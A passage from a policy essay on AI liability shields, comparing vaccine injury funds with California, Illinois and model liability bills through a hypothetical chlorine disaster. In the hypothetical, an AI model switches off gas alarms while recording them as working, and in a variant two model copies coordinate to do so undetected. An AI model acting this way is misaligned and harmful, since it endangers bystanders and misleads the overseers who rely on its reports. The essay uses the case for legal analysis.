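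Other changes would expand the programme instead. Some petitioners' lawyers have threatened to sue unless Kennedy adds more injuries to the Table, and advocates linked to him want as many as 300 new conditions. Kennedy has argued for including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. KFF reports concerns that covering such a common condition could bankrupt the fund. In October 2026, Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, including a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

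A legislature that creates a shield and a fund together also has to decide who can change the list of covered injuries. Victims whose injuries are wrongly left off the list can neither sue nor receive compensation. If the list is too broad, the fund pays for harm the product did not cause and may run out of money.

### The much smaller programme for pandemic products

Congress created a second vaccine shield in 2005, when it feared that a flu pandemic or biological attack might leave the country without drugs and vaccines. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, companies that make or distribute products for a declared health emergency are immune from almost all injury claims. The main exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers COVID-19 vaccines.

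| | Childhood vaccine programme | Pandemic countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Time limit for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
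| Source of money | A tax on each dose | Money that Congress votes |
| Decided claims approved | 50% | 1.9% |

As of 1 June 2026, the pandemic programme had decided 8,004 claims and found only 149 eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid 90 people, and another 6,756 claims were still pending.

The programme rejected many claims without deciding whether the product had hurt the applicant. It rejected 3,081 because necessary medical records were missing, and 2,673 because the applicant had missed the one-year deadline. It rejected another 1,682 for lack of proof or because the injury was not covered. Some of the missing records would no doubt not have supported the claim, but applicants are likely to make mistakes with deadlines and documents when the programme does not pay for lawyers.

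Most payments are small. Of 81 that KFF examined, 60 were below $10,000. Three large ones, the biggest $5.9 million, made up about $10 million of the total of just over $13 million. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, after a swine flu vaccination. Payments can be this low because the programme covers only medical costs and lost earnings that insurance or another source has not paid, plus a death benefit.

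Congress designed the pandemic programme for short emergencies, not for hundreds of millions of vaccinations. A manufacturer asked to produce a new vaccine within months has a stronger claim to protection than one with years to test it. But COVID-19 vaccines have been in routine use for years, and the programme will cover them until the end of 2029. Bills to move them to the childhood vaccine programme have stalled. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reports that the government proposed a rule in July 2026 to add COVID-19 injuries to the pandemic programme's provisions. Until then, the pandemic programme had no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 products, so each applicant had to prove that the product caused their injury.

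### What a fund adds to a shield

A fund can pay people who would have lost in court, because they do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. It can also pay when the manufacturer is bankrupt, as PIP was. If a tax on the product finances the fund, all customers share the cost of injuries that would otherwise fall on the few people hurt.

A fund does much less to make products safer. Every manufacturer of a given type of vaccine pays the same tax per dose, so developing a safer version doesn't lower a manufacturer's tax. In the $20 billion example, the company would owe the same flat tax with or without the $50 million fix, so it would still skip the fix. The government could charge less to companies with better safety records, as insurers do, but a safety record is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that has never happened. A shield with a fund therefore still needs a regulator that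 looks for dangers and can order improvements.

The vaccine fund also works because injuries are rare, fairly steady and mostly of known types, so the government can list them in advance and set a tax to cover them. A single disaster could exhaust a fund of that kind. The trust fund's entire $4.66 billion would cover less than a quarter of the losses from a $20 billion disaster. A fund for harm on that scale would need a government guarantee or a right to collect more from the industry afterwards, as the nuclear pool has. Without either, the fund would pay victims only part of their losses, and the shield would prevent them from recovering the rest from the company.

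## What would happen to victims of a certified AI model

No court has yet heard a claim over a catastrophe caused by a certified AI model. This section applies actual law and bills to a hypothetical accident.

### An accident at three chemical plants

A Californian company develops an AI model that can run industrial equipment with little supervision. Before release, its engineers test the model in a simulated factory and tell it to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. In 3 of 1,000 runs, the model switches off a gas alarm and records it as working. The managers decide the problem is too rare to delay the release. They do not mention it to the private certifier, which does not test for this behaviour and certifies the model.

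A chemicals manufacturer uses the model at plants in California, Ontario and Germany. During a busy week it tells the model to keep all three running. The model switches off alarms at each plant, and chlorine leaks kill 120 people in California, 50 in Ontario and 30 in Germany. Most of the victims lived nearby. The leaks also cause $5 billion of damage. If claims for the deaths average $10 million each, the total comes to $7 billion. The developer could pay $3.5 billion before going bankrupt.

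### If the developer hid the test result

#### SB 813 in three versions

Under the March 2025 version, the developer would only have to show that the certificate was in force when the gas leaked. The victims would then have to prove intentional misconduct. A court might require an intention to cause harm, which the managers did not have, even though they deliberately kept quiet about the test.

The victims' best argument would come from a California case about job references, *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A 13-year-old girl said that a school administrator had molested her, and she sued his former employers for recommending him warmly. The state's supreme court let her case proceed even though she had never seen the references, because her school had relied on them. The chlorine victims could argue that the developer had deceived the certifier in the same way.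 But the court distinguished misleading statements from silence, so the result might depend on whether the developer had told the certifier that its tests found nothing serious.

Victims would have trouble getting evidence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, certifiers had to keep their documents for ten years, and their plans had to cover how developers would disclose risks and how whistleblowers would be protected. But the certifier's files would not include tests the developer never shared with it, so victims would need the developer's files or an employee willing to talk. The developer would ask the judge to end the case based on the certificate before anyone searched those files.

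If the defence succeeded, the victims would have nobody to sue. The chemicals manufacturer could also use the certificate as a defence, and apparently so could a certifier accused of careless work. The committee's staff thought the only party left might be the Attorney General, who had designated the certifier, but California law generally protects public bodies from claims over discretionary licensing decisions. Families would have to rely on their own insurance or, if the victim worked at the plant, workers' compensation.

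The amendment of April 2025 would have changed this result. The court would presume that the developer had taken care only until the victims produced contrary evidence, and the alarm test would be sufficient evidence. The victims would then have to prove ordinary negligence. The developer could reply that 3 failures in 1,000 simulated runs did not justify a delay, but that is a weak answer when a failure can release chlorine. It could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own, because California abolished that defence in October 2025 (GovBuddy, *AB 316*, 2025).

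The presumption covered only developers, so the victims could also sue the manufacturer for carelessness. That would help, because the developer cannot pay $7 billion. In California, each careless defendant can be liable for all of a victim's financial losses, but only for its own share of non-financial losses, such as the loss of a relative's companionship. If the jury assigned the manufacturer 20 per cent of the blame, the developer's bankruptcy could leave much of the compensation for non-financial losses unpaid.

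Under SB 813 as enacted, the victims would have to prove the same negligence but would not have to overcome a presumption. The law does not provide for certifying models, but an independent verification organization (IVO) might instead have audited the developer under a standard the state had identified. The developer could show the jury the audit but could not present it as official approval, because the law states that it is not a recommendation or endorsement by California. The victims would answer that the auditor never saw the alarm test, which would give the jury a good reason to discount the audit.

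The law would give victims little evidence. An IVO's annual report covers its methods, funding and governance, and need not include what it found at a particular company. The IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must keep the redacted material for five years. Victims would have to get the audit and the alarm test through discovery, the ordinary court process that makes each side hand over relevant documents.

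#### Illinois SB 3444

We can imagine that the American plant is in Illinois and that SB 3444 is law. In reality, the bill went back to a Senate committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the shield would cover harm on this scale only if it came from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, a developer seeking the shield would then have to argue that its model had acted alone and done something that would be criminal for a person, while the victims would have to argue that plant staff had been supervising the model or that it had made an innocent mistake.

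If the developer won that argument, the victims could still defeat the shield by showing that the developer was reckless, which roughly means that it consciously disregarded a serious and unjustified risk. The managers knew about the test, but they would testify that they had thought the danger was tiny. The bill does not specify which side has the burden of proof on recklessness.

The developer could also lose the shield by breaking the bill's publication rules. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of the assessments made under its own safety protocol. Leaving out the alarm test could break this rule, but the developer wrote the protocol and could argue that the test was not part of it. It might not need that argument, because a developer with a suitable protocol counts as complying if it has agreed to let a federal agency study its models. The agreement must give the agency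 access to the models, but the bill does not require it to cover the developer's own test results.

If the bill's liability shield held, the victims could recover damages only from the manufacturer, which the bill does not protect, and the developer would keep its $3.5 billion.

#### The strict-liability model bill

Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH bill), the victims would have to prove that the harm passed a threshold, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, that the model caused it, and that the defendant was a frontier developer that had helped create the model. They would not need the alarm test, and the model's certificate would not affect their claim.

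Every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development" would owe the full amount. If the Californian company had built its model on a larger company's, the victims could claim from the larger company too. The bill also cancels contract terms that force victims into arbitration or make customers cover the developer's liability. The manufacturer would be exempt from strict liability, but the victims could still sue it for negligence.

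The bill's weakness is that it neither requires developers to carry insurance nor creates a fund to pay victims. If the Californian company had developed the model alone and the manufacturer had not been careless, half of the $7 billion would go unpaid.

### If nobody foresaw the danger

Suppose instead that the developer ran every test experts recommended and gave the certifier all the results. The model behaves well in each test. It switches off alarms only when two copies of it exchange messages about the same plant, and nobody had thought to test that. A shield is easiest to defend in this case, because the developer was honest and careful.

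But the shield would also change the outcome least. If no reasonable developer would have found the fault, a negligence claim would fail even without the shield. The victims might still argue that the model was a defective product, but the original SB 813 and SB 3444 would block that claim. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product.

| Text | The developer hid the test | Nobody foresaw the danger | Who could have to pay |
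|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Victims must prove intentional misconduct | Victims lose | Probably nobody |
| SB 813, April 2025 amendment | Victims probably win if they obtain the test | Negligence claim fails | Developer and manufacturer, if careless |
| SB 813 as enacted | The same | Negligence claim fails | The same |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Depends on recklessness and on what the developer published | Victims lose against the developer | Manufacturer, if careless; developer, if it loses the shield |
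| ARCH bill | Victims win without the test | Victims win | Frontier developers in the chain; manufacturer, if careless |

Supporters of shields reply that an honest developer cannot count on winning. Jurors who have heard that 200 people died may find it hard to believe that nobody could have predicted the deaths. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) fears that judges and juries without expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back in their competition with China. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, when he published the paper.

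The worry about hindsight is reasonable, but a narrower rule, such as the European defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, would address it. A certificate would protect even a developer that should have discovered the defect.

Under the ARCH bill, even an honest developer would have to pay for the harm its model causes. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for this kind of strict liability since 2024. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The argument is strongest for bystanders. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant, for example, has no contract with the AI developer, earns nothing from the model and had no way to test it.

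Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A model may help millions of people who pay little or nothing for it, and full liability could keep it off the market. That is a good reason for the public to share the cost of accidents, but not a reason for 200 families to bear it.

### What today's assessments can establish

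A safe harbour for honest developers assumes that a certifier can tell whether a model is safe. Aviation and drug regulators know how to interpret their test results, although the 737 MAX showed that some tests rest on poor evidence. AI assessors are still working out what to measure.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from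 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much wider access for a second review, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

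A pass-or-fail certificate would leave out most of this. If METR had been certifying the models in July, its best guess might have justified a pass. But the main reason for that pass would weaken as the models became more capable, and a court applying the first version of SB 813 would never consider the doubts about Anthropic's methods.

Detailed criticism can be useful without a liability shield. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

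Victims of a certified model would see less of the safety evidence than its assessor. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the public version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but a victim's lawyer could not use the public version to check whether METR was right. A court can order a company to produce the full evidence and can keep it confidential, but a safe harbour that ended the case early would prevent this.

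### Updates, misuse and new institutions

AI models also change more often than aircraft, and Ball notes that developers update theirs almost weekly. He would rather regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. The California amendments of April 2025 instead specified that certifiers would assess particular models, not companies.

Victims face problems whether the certificate covers the model or the company. If it covers a model that the developer has updated ten times, lawyers will argue about whether the version at the chemical plants was the certified one, much as Arconic's lawyers could have argued over cassettes and colours. If it covers the company, the safe harbour may protect the developer from liability for models that the certifier never examined.

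Much of the harm from AI may also involve criminals. Suppose terrorists used the model to break into the plants' control systems and cause the leaks, and the developer had hidden a test showing how easily users could bypass the model's safeguards. Safety reviews of aircraft and medical devices offer less guidance in such cases, because they mostly concern accidental failures.

Ball designed his shield to cover misuse. He compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which do not have to compensate the victims when a customer uses the network for fraud. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water for long if the seller were liable for everything the drinkers did afterwards.

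This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse. It is less persuasive against negligence liability, which would make them pay only for failing to take a reasonable precaution. AI developers also have more precautions available than a telephone company does. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility.

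The proposed liability shield would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, so the terrorists' victims could probably still sue the developer over the hidden test. If the developer had been merely careless, the shield would block that suit. The victims could then sue the terrorists, who would be unlikely to have the money to pay damages, and perhaps the manufacturer for poor security.

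In other ways the comparison with older industries may be too pessimistic. The FAA had relied on Boeing's employees for decades, and the BBA depended on manufacturers' fees. Legislators setting up AI oversight can avoid some of these arrangements by requiring developers to share every safety test and give certifiers direct access to their models. After an accident, investigators could also rerun the model that caused it if the developer had kept a copy and the relevant records.

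As another safeguard, Ball proposes that developers lose their protection if the government revokes their certifier's licence for negligence. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would leave several innocent companies unprotected at once. And revocation would help people already hurt only if it applied to past harm.

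Lawsuits are also limited by what a developer can pay. The most valuable AI companies could pay $7 billion, but none could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. An essay published by Lawfare therefore treats tort law as important but secondary, and would probably favour regulation if only one were possible. A reply to this kind of argument, published by LawAI, is that regulators must decide in advance which risks are acceptable, which experts disagree about, whereas liability grows with the actual harm. Liability has that advantage while assessments are as uncertain as METR's, but only for harm that the developer can pay for.

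### A certificate issued abroad

The Ontario and German families could sue at home or try to sue in California. No treaty requires the courts of all three places to accept a certificate issued in any of them as a full defence, but this example assumes that one does.

Without the treaty, the German families would have the stronger claim at home. If the European Union's new Product Liability Directive applied to the model, they would not have to prove negligence, whereas the Ontario families would. A German court could also order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume the model defective if the developer refused. The treaty would take away both claims because of a certificate from a Californian body that neither Canada nor Germany had chosen. If the standard turned out to be poor, Canadian and German legislators could not correct it on their own.

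Suing in California might not solve the problem. German families would have a reason to try, since German courts commonly award a close relative only around €10,000 for grief. But an American judge could tell them to sue at home, as a federal judge did with the Grenfell claimants, and their own courts would then have to apply the treaty. The ARCH bill seems to cover foreign victims, because it applies whenever the model was available in the state, but a judge might still decide that a German court was the better place to hear the case.

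The PIP implants also crossed borders more easily than compensation did, and a treaty shield would widen that gap for AI.

Existing treaties take a more moderate approach. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. That allows an aircraft to fly abroad, but it does not stop passengers' families from suing the manufacturer. The main nuclear liability conventions, from the 1960s, do restrict claims across borders, but in exchange they make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of carelessness and require it to have insurance or other financial security.

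An international AI certificate would spare developers from having to satisfy dozens of assessors, and would let countries that cannot test models themselves rely on those that can. Ball sees no current path to a global system, but thinks private certifiers could work across borders more easily than governments. These are good reasons for countries to let certified models onto their markets, but not to stop people from suing when a certified model kills someone.

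### Narrower shields

#### Protection from punitive damages

The mildest shield would protect certified developers only from punitive damages, the least predictable part of an award. The families could still claim the full $7 billion.

The disadvantage of this shield is weaker deterrence. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller AI accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. He reasons that no court can collect enough after the catastrophe itself. If the alarms had first failed at one plant and three people had died, a large award might have made the developer fix the fault before 200 died. The shield would prevent such an award. It would also protect the managers who hid the test, unless the law made an exception for concealment.

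#### Losing the shield for hiding information

The law could instead give developers broader protection but withdraw it if they act recklessly or withhold information. The families could then sue over the hidden test if they proved that the exception applied. Michigan's fraud exception failed partly because patients had to prove what the company intended and how the regulator would have reacted.

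A better rule would require the developer to prove that it had given the certifier all its safety tests. The developer would then lose the shield because of the missing alarm test, whatever its managers had intended. Developers might respond by flooding certifiers with documents, as the Supreme Court feared drug and device companies would do to the FDA. They would also have a reason to run fewer tests, since they could not be accused of hiding a test they never ran, so the law would also have to require a minimum set of tests. Even then, the families would have no claim if the developer was honest and nobody foresaw the danger.

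#### A presumption instead of a defence

Ball suggests a presumption of reasonable care as a weaker alternative to his full protection. It could apply to all claims, or only to those above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Legislators could also remove all protection above the threshold, which is the reverse of SB 3444. Ball accepts that some developers might not join a scheme that offered only a presumption, and that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

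With $5 billion of damage, the families would face a presumption at most, and its effect would depend on what they needed to overcome it. The hidden alarm test would have been enough under the California amendment. Under a rule like the Texas one, the test would help them only if the exception for withheld information covered private certifiers.

#### A shield with a compensation fund

If nobody foresaw the danger, the families could recover money only through strict liability, a fund or a claim against a careless manufacturer. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money paid out in American tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine programme. At those rates, victims would receive $1.75 billion of $3.5 billion paid through lawsuits, but almost $3 billion if the same amount were paid through a fund. The real difference would probably be smaller, because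 victims of a single accident can share evidence and lawyers.

A fund should be able to recover its payments from a developer that hid a danger. Otherwise, honest developers would pay for the dishonest one through their contributions. If a treaty removed foreign victims' claims, the fund would have to compensate those victims too.

Supporters of shields may object that these conditions would slow innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that new technologies have flourished where liability was limited, citing COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches, social media and software.

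Rocket launches are a poor example of a simple liability shield. The companies involved in an American launch agree not to sue one another, but people on the ground can still sue. The launch company must carry insurance for those claims, up to a limit, and the government may cover part of a larger loss if Congress approves the money. A similar arrangement for AI would make the families more likely to collect what a court awarded them. People hurt by a danger nobody foresaw would still need strict liability to win an award.
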